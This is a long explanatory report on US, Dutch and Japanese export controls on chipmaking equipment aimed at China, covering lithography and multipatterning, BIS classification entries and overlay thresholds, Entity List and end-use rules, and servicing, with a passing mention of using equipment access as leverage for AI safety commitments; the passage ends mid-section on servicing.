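# Export Controls on Chipmaking Equipment and Their Possible Use for AI Safety Conditions

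## Chipmaking equipment and the basics of export control

Export controls on chipmaking equipment are government rules that limit foreign sales of the machines, parts and software used to make computer chips. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build most of the advanced machines, aim their controls mainly at China. The immediate purpose is to stop Chinese firms from producing the most advanced chips at home, especially the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments justify the current controls on military and security grounds. A newer idea is that supplier countries could also use access to the machines as leverage for AI safety, by selling them only if the buyer or its government makes commitments about how it will develop, test or limit AI. No known control on chipmaking equipment currently includes such a condition.

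### How a chip is made

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), a guide from the Dutch toolmaker ASML, describes how a fab, or chip factory, processes the wafer. A deposition machine first lays a thin film on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a layer that reacts to light. The wafer then enters a lithography machine, which shines ultraviolet light through a plate carrying the blueprint of one layer of the chip and shrinks the image onto the photoresist. The light changes the photoresist chemically, so a developing fluid can wash part of it away. Gases or chemical baths then etch the uncovered film, leaving the pattern behind. At some stages, another machine fires ions into the silicon to tune how it conducts electricity, which forms transistors, the chip's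 tiny switches.

Cleaning machines remove leftover resist and stray particles between these steps, and inspection machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. The wafer goes through this cycle many times because a chip has dozens of layers. The whole process involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months from design to production. At the end, a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips. Packaging then fixes each chip to a base that carries signals in and out. Makers of AI processors also place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, right beside the processor at this stage, because the processor needs it to run at full speed.

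Lithography determines how small the transistors can be, and shorter wavelengths of light draw finer lines. The best of the older machines, called immersion DUV, send deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. A fab without EUV can still make fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, with extra deposition and etching in between, but the work is slower and errors build up. One EUV exposure can replace three or four such cycles on a "seven-nanometre" chip (the label names a generation of technology and no longer measures any particular part), according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*. The workaround relies heavily on etching and deposition machines, which is one reason governments that want to limit advanced chipmaking restrict more than lithography machines.

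### The toolmakers and their prices

ASML makes lithography machines and is the only company that makes EUV ones. Applied Materials, an American firm, has the widest range, including deposition, etching and ion implantation. Lam Research, also American, concentrates on etching and deposition, while KLA, the third large US supplier, concentrates on inspection and measurement. Japan's Tokyo Electron sells machines that coat wafers with resist and develop them, along with deposition, etching and cleaning tools. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks these companies as the five largest suppliers in both 2024 and 2025, with ASML first at $27.5 billion in revenue. The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*, an unsigned online guide, puts their combined share of the market for wafer-processing machines at roughly 70% to 75%, and Tokyo Electron's share of coating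 and developing machines at 91%. The guide is a weak source, but its percentages fit the general picture of an industry in which a few companies in a few countries hold positions that rivals find very hard to challenge.

A new fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and equipment accounts for 70% to 80% of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Single machines range from $5 million to $10 million for the cheapest to nearly $400 million for the most expensive, which are EUV machines. *Lithography systems*, from heise, gives a price of €170 million to €200 million for a standard EUV machine and around €350 million for the newest type, High-NA EUV, whose optics resolve finer detail.

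ASML sold only 48 of its most expensive machines, the EUV systems, in 2025, compared with 279 of the older DUV types, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Most of the wider trade in chipmaking equipment does not involve the frontier. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put world sales at $135 billion in 2025, of which buyers in China spent $49.3 billion, more than a third. After three years of tightening controls, China was still a very large customer, mostly for machines that the rules still allow.

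### From machines to computing power

AI developers need computing power to train their models and run them for users. That computing power comes from advanced chips, and the number of advanced chips a country can make depends on the machines in its fabs. Every wafer has to pass through every kind of machine, so a shortage of one kind with no good substitute limits the output of the whole production line. A country can buy chips instead of making them, unless the sellers' governments restrict those too.

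In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) called advanced chips the United States' largest advantage over China in AI. McGuire estimated that the best American AI chips were then five times better than China's best and came in much greater quantity. McGuire is concerned about equipment because a China that could match allied chipmaking would no longer need permission to buy advanced chips.

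Export controls on chips and on chipmaking machines work on different timescales. Data centres replace chips as they wear out or fall behind, so each new generation gives the exporting government another chance to decide what to sell. If it regrets approving a shipment, the damage is limited to that shipment. Approving machines, however, in effect approves all the chips they will later make. For example, a new production line that finished 1,000 wafers a month and got 50 large processors from each would make 600,000 chips a year, before accounting for defects, and it may run for many years.

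The seller still has some hold over a machine after the sale, because complex machines need spare parts, software and expert repair. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. The company attributed the growth in that income partly to the rising number of machines in use.

Machine controls also have practical advantages. It is easier to track 48 EUV systems a year than large numbers of processors small enough to carry in a suitcase, and a country that cannot buy the machine would need a long time to build one. According to IAPS, ASML needed €6 billion and 17 years of research to bring EUV to market at scale. However, the controls take effect slowly because machines delivered earlier keep working. Broad controls also restrict a lot of harmless trade, since many tools can make ordinary chips for cars and appliances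 as well as advanced ones.

Controls on chips and on chipmaking machines also depend on each other. Blocking only chips gives the buyer a strong reason to make its own, but the buyer can go on importing chips if only the machines are blocked. In November 2026 the US government went beyond chips and machines, announcing that data centres anywhere in the world would need a US licence to supply large volumes of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

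### Licences and refusals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the main US rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rarely ban a sale outright. More often, they require the exporter to get a licence, or official permission, before shipping. This requirement can still apply after the goods have left the United States. A company in Singapore that wants to send a US-made etching machine on to China, which is called a re-export, may need a US licence even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

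When an export requires a licence, the exporter must apply to BIS, which judges the application under one of several review policies. Under a policy of denial, BIS refuses the application. Under a presumption of denial, its default is to refuse, but it may make exceptions, as it confirmed in October 2023, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Under case-by-case review, BIS has no default answer. BIS can therefore loosen a control by changing the review policy, without changing the list of restricted goods. It did this in January 2026, when it moved applications to sell certain AI chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

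BIS can still approve large exports to companies under special licensing restrictions. The Congressional Research Service notes that between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both of which were already under such restrictions.

BIS can also waive the need to apply for a licence. A licence exception is a standing permission for trade that meets set terms. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes one that BIS created in September 2024, when it placed worldwide controls on some advanced chipmaking tools. That exception is linked to other countries' adoption of their own controls. BIS can approve a particular foreign facility in advance as a "validated end-user", which lets it receive specified goods without a separate licence each time.

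### What a control can act on

A government can attach a licence requirement to the item, the buyer, the use or the person helping. For example, a US company can generally ship a deposition machine that is not on any list of restricted items to an ordinary Chinese maker of car chips without a licence. It may need one if the customer is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. According to the risk-data firm Kharon, BIS added SMIC in 2020 to its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that face special licensing requirements. If the customer is on no list but plans to use the machine for advanced chips, that use triggers the requirement. An American engineer who flies out to help that production line may also need a licence, even if the machine itself falls outside US rules, because BIS restricts what "US persons" do to support advanced chipmaking in China.

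For the most sensitive machines, BIS lists the item and requires a licence to export it to an entire country, whoever the buyer is. Other supplier countries keep their own lists. Japan designated 23 items in 2023, according to *The Full Picture of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Hamamoto, 2026). A separate US rule, the foreign direct product rule, extends US jurisdiction to some machines that companies build abroad with US technology.

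### The official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs it to control goods that could strengthen threatening militaries, spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS said it aimed to restrict China's military modernisation and its ability to violate human rights, while interfering with trade no more than necessary.

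The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a fuller argument in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It reasoned that advanced chips could help China design and test weapons and run mass surveillance, and that domestic production is another way for China to get them. It also cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of turning civilian technical advances into military ones. BIS justified new limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) partly by the danger that advanced AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction or support powerful cyberattacks. People who work on AI safety have similar concerns, but BIS's remedy is to keep the hardware from China, and it does not address how carefully recipients of the hardware will build or test AI.

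In practice, the controls also serve aims other than security. The Congressional Research Service describes a parallel aim of sustaining the American lead and slowing Chinese competitors. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier, finds that the government has increasingly used controls as a tool of foreign policy since early 2025. The clearest case is the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it less than two months later because of trade talks with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. A government willing to trade a security control for commercial concessions could perhaps also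 trade one for safety commitments, though the other side would have reason to doubt that the deal would last.

Congress may take a larger role in export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to tighten their own equipment controls, is tied to the annual US defence bill but could be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

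| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands, at US urging, blocks sales of EUV machines to China | IAPS |
| May 2020 | BIS extends its reach to foreign chips made for Huawei with US equipment | Congressional Research Service |
| 2020 | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List | Kharon |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips, machines for making them and help from US persons | Bureau of Industry and Security |
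| 2023 | Japan designates 23 items for control | Hamamoto |
| October 2023 | BIS adds more types of chipmaking equipment | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| September 2024 | BIS places worldwide controls on some advanced chipmaking tools | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM, more machines and 140 Entity List names, and widens its reach abroad | Congressional Research Service |
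| September 2025 | BIS revokes validated end-user status for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China, effective 31 December | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule | Miller & Chevalier |
| January 2026 | BIS eases its licence policy for some AI chips, but not for chipmaking machines | Morgan Lewis |
| February 2026 | Applied Materials agrees to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports of equipment | Miller & Chevalier |
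| November 2026 | Washington announces licensing for large-scale computing services to Chinese-headquartered firms | CNA |
| December 2026 | The MATCH Act remains pending in Congress | IO+ |

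## Which machines are restricted and how the limits are set

Countrywide licence requirements apply to every buyer, so their effect depends heavily on how BIS describes the machines. The rules stop sales of ordinary equipment if the description is too broad, and miss machines that can do nearly the same job if it is too narrow.

BIS built its list in three main rounds. In October 2022 it created entry 3B090, which mainly covered machines that deposit metals such as cobalt and tungsten. A year later it removed that entry, moved most of its contents into two long-standing entries, 3B001 and 3B002, and added machines for lithography, etching and cleaning. In December 2024 it added 24 more types of equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

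### What the classification numbers mean

Each listed item has an Export Control Classification Number. In 3B001, for example, the 3 means electronics and the B means production or testing equipment. A D in place of the B means software, and an E means technical know-how. The remaining digits identify the entry.

Entry 3B001 covers machines for making chips, and 3B002 covers machines for testing and inspecting them. Both contain some older items. BIS requires a licence to ship the machines aimed at advanced chips to Macau or any of 24 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a think-tank analysis of the December 2024 rules. The requirement applies worldwide for a few items, including some of the newest etching machines and EUV masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern.

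The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entries 3B993 and 3B994 in December 2024. They cover machines that help make advanced chips but that BIS judges also have legitimate uses in older production. BIS restricts these machines for particular users and uses rather than for whole countries. The more ordinary equipment in 3B991 and 3B992 generally needs no licence for China.

The December 2024 rule mostly tightened the controls, but its new 3B993 entry loosened some of them. BIS moved seven kinds of machine from 3B001 to 3B993, including less advanced DUV lithography machines and several etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning tools. BIS no longer thought these machines warranted a countrywide license requirement.

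### What counts as an advanced chip

Many of the rules depend on whether a fab makes "advanced-node" chips, and BIS has a separate test for each of three kinds of chip.

Logic chips, which include AI processors, count if they use non-planar transistors or belong to the "16/14 nanometre" generation or later. A non-planar transistor rises from the silicon as a fin or a stack of sheets instead of lying flat. BIS uses a 2016 industry roadmap to define the node number. The transistor test applies regardless of the label, so a chip with fin-shaped transistors would count even if its maker sold it as "22 nanometre".

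NAND chips, the flash memory that stores data in phones and data centres, count as advanced if they have 128 layers or more. Their makers add capacity mainly by stacking layers, so line width would be a poor test.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had more trouble setting limits for DRAM, the working memory from which manufacturers build HBM. Until December 2024, a DRAM chip counted as advanced if its half-pitch, roughly the width of its finest lines, was 18 nm or less. BIS found that fabs could pack in much more memory while staying above 18 nm, either by redesigning the memory cell or by stacking chips. The old test also missed HBM. BIS replaced it with a test that covered chips with either a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The new rule was inconsistent, because the limit was in gigabits but an explanatory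 note measured capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. In January 2025 BIS widened the DRAM test again, to cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres or densities above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added chips with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the chips in a stack.

### How fine a pattern a machine can print

A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

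smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, which equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer. The factor k₁ represents the rest of the process, such as the photoresist and the angle of the light, and its physical minimum for a single exposure is 0.25.

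An immersion DUV machine uses 193 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, so its resolution limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. The same formula gives about 10 nm for a standard EUV machine, which uses 13.5 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 0.33.

BIS uses this formula in 3B001, with k₁ fixed at 0.25. The entry covers every lithography machine of this kind that uses a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, so it includes EUV machines without any further test. A machine that uses a wavelength of 193 nm or longer is covered only if the formula gives 45 nm or less and the machine also meets a limit on alignment.

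The 45 nm limit separates immersion machines from older "dry" machines. A lens needs a numerical aperture of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nm with 193 nm light, and no lens working in air can exceed 1. If BIS had fixed k₁ at 0.35, an immersion machine would have been rated at 50 nm and fallen outside the control.

### Printing one layer in several passes

The 36 nm limit applies to a single exposure. According to CSIS, SMIC makes "seven-nanometre" chips, including AI processors for Huawei, by making repeated exposures with immersion DUV machines, a technique known as multipatterning.

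The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks. To make lines 18 nm wide with 18 nm gaps, a fab first prints every other line, at a spacing the machine can print, and etches those lines into a hard film. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 36 nm and prints the lines in between.

Spacer patterning multiplies the lines without a second exposure. The fab prints ridges, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls. It then removes the ridges, leaving two walls for each one, which serve as the template for twice as many lines. The fab can repeat the process to double the number again. In theory this takes an immersion machine from 36 nm to 18 nm and then to 9 nm. But the resulting lines are long and parallel, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into a useful circuit.

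A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as much lithography time as a layer that needs one, so the fab has to buy more machines or produce fewer wafers.

Each pass can also ruin chips. If each pass ruined 2% of the chips on a wafer, to use an illustrative figure, four passes would leave about 92% intact and 20 passes about 67%. A company with state support may accept yields that would bankrupt a commercial rival, so multipatterning makes advanced chips more expensive and scarcer, but not impossible to make.

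### Why the DUV limit is about alignment

Overlay is how closely a new pattern lines up with one already on the wafer. In the two-mask example, if the second exposure lands 2.4 nm off target, two 18 nm gaps become 15.6 nm and 20.4 nm wide. The narrower gap loses 13% of its width, compared with 8% for a 1.5 nm error. With 9 nm gaps, the 2.4 nm error would remove more than a quarter of the space, and neighbouring wires might touch.

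ASML's main immersion models share a numerical aperture of 1.35 and therefore the same 36 nm resolution limit, so resolution could not separate newer immersion machines from older ones. The models differ in speed and overlay, and the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to the importance of overlay for multipatterning.

BIS sets the limits by "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a machine lines up one pattern with another that the same machine printed. Immersion machines rated at 1.50 nm or less require a countrywide licence. Those rated above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm fall under 3B993. Government sources told CSIS that the countrywide limit restricts machines that perform at least as well as ASML's NXT:2000i. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i fall under 3B993.

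Overlay is a convenient measure because manufacturers already publish it, but the published figure describes a machine under favourable conditions. A busy fab may print successive layers on different machines, and those layers align less closely than layers printed on the same machine. Overlay matters less for the lines in spacer patterning, because the side walls set their positions, but the later cuts must still be aligned accurately.

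### Limits for the other machines

Deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection machines have no equivalent of the resolution formula, so BIS identifies the structures an advanced chip contains and describes the machine that makes each one.

Some of the etching limits are based on how fabs make the newest logic transistors, in which the gate that switches the current wraps around thin sheets of silicon. Fabs stack alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and then remove only the silicon-germanium, so BIS restricts machines that etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Other limits are based on memory production, in which fabs cut very deep, narrow holes. In December 2024 BIS added machines that etch holes for through-silicon vias at least ten times deeper than they are wide, with depth varying by no more than 2% across the wafer, while removing more than seven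 micrometres of silicon a minute. BIS believes these proportions describe advanced packaging and exclude older uses. The speed and uniformity matter because a slow or uneven machine is of little use for mass production.

The longest part of 3B001 covers deposition machines. These include machines that lay down cobalt, tungsten, ruthenium or molybdenum for the tiny contacts and wires inside a chip. Machines that deposit insulating films are also covered, both for the films between closely packed wires, which must store little charge, and for those in a DRAM cell, which must help it hold as much charge as possible. BIS also restricts machines that deposit dense carbon masks, because multipatterning relies on these masks to transfer fine patterns cleanly.

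The difficult part of cleaning a wafer is drying it, because the surface tension of the evaporating liquid can topple the tall, thin structures on an advanced chip. BIS restricts cleaning machines that avoid this by treating the surface first, drying with carbon dioxide under high pressure, or turning a solid straight into gas.

Two entries cover inspection equipment. 3B002 places countrywide controls on machines that inspect EUV masks, and 3B993 restricts several machines that inspect patterned wafers for defects of 21 nm or smaller, along with some that measure overlay. The software controls cover programs for designing chips for multipatterning and "computational lithography" programs, which adjust the pattern on a mask so that it prints more accurately.

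BIS now sets two limits for several types of machine. Countrywide controls apply above the higher limit, and narrower controls apply between the two. The table gives the main measurements, though most entries have further conditions.

| Machine | Countrywide control (3B001) | Control by user or use (3B993) |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV lithography | Overlay of 1.50 nm or better | Overlay above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm |
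| Imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist | Overlay better than 1.5 nm | Overlay above 1.5 nm, up to 4.0 nm |
| Directional dry etching | Gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds; at least 20 separate temperature zones | Under 500 milliseconds; at least 10 zones |
| Deposition of silicon-carbon insulating film | Openings under 35 nm, repeating every 45 nm or less | Openings under 70 nm, repeating every 100 nm or less |
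| Deposition of DRAM insulator | Holes over 200 times deeper than wide | Holes over 50 times deeper than wide |
| Deposition of carbon masks | Density above 1.7 g/cm³ and thickness above 2 micrometres | Density above 1.6 g/cm³ |

The etching machines in the third row also need a licence for every other destination in the world.

### The Dutch and Japanese lists

The Netherlands and Japan drew up their lists after talks with Washington. Japan's 23 categories took effect in July 2023 and cover every major stage of production, which reflects the breadth of its equipment industry. The Dutch list of September 2023 was much shorter and mainly covered ASML's lithography machines and a few deposition tools. Neither list names China. The Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

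| Function | United States, December 2024 | Netherlands | Japan, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV; immersion DUV in two bands, up to 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm; imprint | EUV; immersion DUV up to 1.50 nm from 2023 and up to 2.40 nm from 2024 | 4 categories |
| Deposition | Metals, insulators, carbon masks, crystal growth | Certain atomic-layer, crystal-growth and insulator tools | 11 categories |
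| Etching | Silicon-germanium removal, deep holes, through-silicon vias | Not on the 2023 list | 3 categories |
| Cleaning | Advanced drying; removal of oxides and residue | Not on the 2023 list | 3 categories |
| Heat treatment | Vacuum reflow of metals; very brief heating above 1,000°C | Not on the 2023 list | 1 category |
| Inspection | EUV masks; fine defects; overlay | Some measuring and inspection tools from 2025 | 1 category |

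The number of categories on a control list is a poor measure of its strictness, because one entry can cover a whole class of machines while another covers a single process. The Dutch lithography entry probably matters more than many of the others combined, because ASML dominates advanced lithography.

The US list has changed in smaller ways since December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is mainly about how chip manufacturers check their customers, but it also amended parts of the December text. A bureau chart cites a lithography entry, 3B001.f.6, that the December 2024 list did not contain. The MATCH Act, still pending in Congress, would widen the range of restricted machines much further.

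### How well the limits hold

Any numerical limit creates a best machine that is still allowed. ASML rates the NXT:1980i at about 1.6 nm of overlay and the NXT:2000i at about 1.4 nm, so a difference of 0.2 nm decides whether the countrywide US control applies. That difference affects yield, but it does not determine whether a machine can make advanced chips. BIS accepts this, since it created 3B993 for machines that "enable" advanced production. US rules therefore restrict the NXT:1980i mainly through checks on who will use it and for what, while the Dutch requirement covers the model itself.

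A government could avoid the problem by dropping the overlay test and restricting every immersion machine. This rule would be simpler and harder to get around, but it would also block sales to fabs that make only older chips, and ASML would lose a lot of legitimate business.

Manufacturers can also improve machines after delivery by fitting better parts or installing new software, and fabs can add measuring equipment that feeds corrections back to a lithography machine. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with controls on two kinds of measuring equipment. One measures the shape of a wafer before exposure so that the lithography machine can compensate for it. The other measures overlay after the resist has developed and uses the result to correct later wafers. BIS also restricted parts that raise the output of a listed DUV machine by more than 1%, along with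 related software and know-how. Even small gains in output matter when each layer needs several exposures.

Some machines can be upgraded without new hardware. A manufacturer may ship a machine with features switched off and later sell a software key that activates them. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that such a key can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one, but it left its existing policies on these keys unchanged. It also listed requests to service a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work as a warning sign. This safeguard depends on the service engineer noticing the change and the company being willing to act on it.

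Limits are hardest to set for tools that serve both old and new chips. After the first round of controls, companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) that several of the limits covered long-established technology. One commenter said that fabs had used a listed method of depositing tungsten for more than two decades on chips of the 90 nm generation and larger. BIS narrowed that entry and changed "capable of" to "designed for", which exempts machines that could do the restricted work but were designed for something else. BIS also dropped an entry on thin cobalt layers, which had covered equipment widely used for 65 nm chips.

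BIS kept a third entry despite a similar complaint and moved it to 3B001 as paragraph d.11. Fourteen months later it deleted the paragraph, after finding that the measurements did not describe the machines it wanted to restrict and that other paragraphs already covered them. Even specialists who had industry comments to work from had trouble turning a policy goal into a technical description.

Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by CSIS, argued that most deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring tools for 7 nm and even 5 nm chips could plausibly also be used for older 28 nm chips. They claimed that equipment companies were selling China almost everything they offered. CSIS calls these claims provocative, and they do not establish how many of the machines ended up making advanced chips. But there is a real weakness in the controls if a tool suits both kinds of production,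 because the seller cannot tell from its specifications which kind the buyer has in mind.

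## Restrictions on buyers, uses, staff and servicing

Many machines can be used to make both old and new chips, so BIS also regulates who buys a machine, what the buyer makes with it and who maintains it. A US toolmaker may need a licence to ship a basic cleaning machine or a spare pump that meets none of the technical criteria in entry 3B001.

### The Entity List

For each organisation on the Entity List, BIS specifies which items need a licence and how it will review applications, so two listed companies can face quite different restrictions.

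In 2018 Fujian Jinhua became the first Chinese chipmaker to lose free access to US equipment in this way. It nearly went out of business, according to McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had worked on the controls in government. Huawei followed in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. The effect of a listing is not always so severe. In his November 2025 testimony, McGuire pointed out that several listed SMIC subsidiaries, including SMIC Tianjin, were subject to more lenient review policies than their parent and could still receive equipment.

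The 140 additions of December 2024 went well beyond chipmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has now listed most of China's toolmakers, including ACM Research (Shanghai), which makes wafer-cleaning machines. It also gave some fabs a Footnote 5 designation, which it uses for companies that an interdepartmental committee has found to be involved in advanced-node production or at risk of becoming involved. BIS can therefore act before a fab has made any advanced chips. The designation also brings more foreign-made goods under US licensing.

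Companies can get around any list of names by creating new ones. McGuire gave the committee examples of Chinese fabs that remained off the list despite close ties to companies on it. Some Huawei-affiliated fabs were across the street from listed ones. SMIC had new sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that were publicly described as 28 nm projects, but McGuire believed they were working on much finer technology. CXMT, one of the four largest Chinese chipmakers, was not on the list.

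### Majority-owned affiliates

BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed ones. The 50% test adds together the direct and indirect stakes of all listed owners (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). For example, if SMIC owned 30% of a new fab and Huawei owned 25%, the restrictions would cover the fab even though neither company had a majority. The fab would also inherit its owners' strictest licence terms.

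The rule is still suspended. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended it to 10 January 2027. China agreed to suspend the worldwide application of its new export controls on rare earths in exchange for the original one-year suspension, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. During the suspension, BIS applies its older "legally distinct" standard, under which the restrictions generally cover only the listed organisations themselves, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The ownership test will return in January unless BIS acts again.

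The Affiliates Rule would not cover some of the fabs that worry McGuire even if it were in force, because Huawei can support a fab with money, technology and orders without owning half of it.

### Supplying an advanced fab

Exports to an unlisted buyer can also require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced an end-use control in October 2022, and the current version is in its *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. The control covers any item under US jurisdiction, listed or not, if the exporter knows that the item will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility where advanced-node production takes place.

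The test applies to the facility, not the machine. A supplier would need a licence to sell an ordinary etching machine to a facility that makes 7 nm chips, even if the customer meant to use the machine only for 28 nm chips.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and a company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. But the exporter still has to judge what happens inside a customer's fab largely from what the customer discloses, and a customer that wants the machine has a reason to understate its plans.

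### US persons

The end-use rule applies only to goods under US jurisdiction. A separate rule covers "US persons", whatever the origin of the goods. These include citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law. According to the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, they need a licence to ship an item to an advanced Chinese fab, facilitate the shipment, or install or service the item there, if they know what the fab does.

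The rule covers only fabs whose owner or ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another restricted destination, so it does not apply in the same way to a South Korean company's plant in China. According to the National Law Review, it also excludes clerical work, such as preparing financial documents, and development work that does not directly involve supplying or servicing specific items for advanced fabs. These exclusions do not protect someone who knows of a violation.

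The US-person rule still matters for companies not on the Entity List. McGuire noted that it covered support for CXMT, but argued that the controls on equipment and technical help were much harder to enforce because CXMT was not listed.

### Letters to named companies

The rules on use work poorly when outsiders disagree about what a fab makes. BIS can settle the question for particular suppliers by notifying them in an "is-informed" letter that they now need a licence for certain shipments. The letter takes effect without the long process of writing a regulation.

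In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent such letters to at least a handful of equipment companies about two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Reuters' sources believed the recipients included Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. One facility, Fab 6 in Shanghai, belongs to Huali, Hua Hong's contract-chipmaking business, whose website described it as a 28/22 nm plant. The website did not mention the other facility, 8a, which the sources thought was still under construction.

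A supplier that relied on the website could have concluded that it needed no licence. But Reuters had reported a month earlier that Huali was preparing to make 7 nm chips, which only SMIC could then make in China. Huali had started the research at Fab 6 in 2025 with help from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, and planned to process a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei planned to move some of its AI chip production from SMIC to Huali.

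One of Reuters' sources said that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales. Applied Materials' shares fell 5.8% on the day of the news, and KLA's and Lam's fell somewhat less. How much the letters slowed Hua Hong is less clear, since it may be able to buy replacements from Chinese or other foreign companies. McGuire welcomed the letters but told Reuters that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the US toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

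The main advantage of a letter is speed. Its main drawback is that only the companies that receive it learn of the new requirement directly, so a competitor may go on selling in good faith. In 2022, BIS sent letters to the same three toolmakers about advanced Chinese fabs and to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips. It later dealt with this drawback by turning the restrictions into general rules. The Trump administration has used letters fairly often but has not always followed them with regulations.

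### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Restrictions on finished machines would matter much less if China could build its own. Toolmakers buy some of their subsystems, such as vacuum pumps, gas-delivery units, plasma power generators, and the precision stages that move wafers. A Chinese company that can import these subsystems has a much easier job than one that has to develop them all.

Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties raised this problem in a February 2026 letter to the secretaries of state and commerce (Office of Rep. Gregory W. Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). They gave the example of electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place with static electricity, and warned that China could make the existing controls irrelevant by replacing foreign machines entirely.

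The United States restricts parts in two main ways. It controls sophisticated components specially designed for machines that are under countrywide control. It has also put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which blocks less specialised US parts from reaching them. A general-purpose pump that needs no licence to go to a Chinese food company may need one to go to a listed toolmaker.

These restrictions are less effective when Chinese toolmakers can buy comparable parts elsewhere. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems, and toolmakers often design a machine to accept competing versions of the same part, according to McGuire. As of November 2025, allied governments restricted only components specially designed for the machines they controlled countrywide. A Chinese toolmaker that lost its American supplier could therefore often buy from a Japanese one.

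### Why servicing matters

As a lithography machine's parts wear and its settings drift, alignment gets worse, which is especially harmful in multipatterning. Engineers replace worn parts, recalibrate the machine and update the software that corrects for small deviations.

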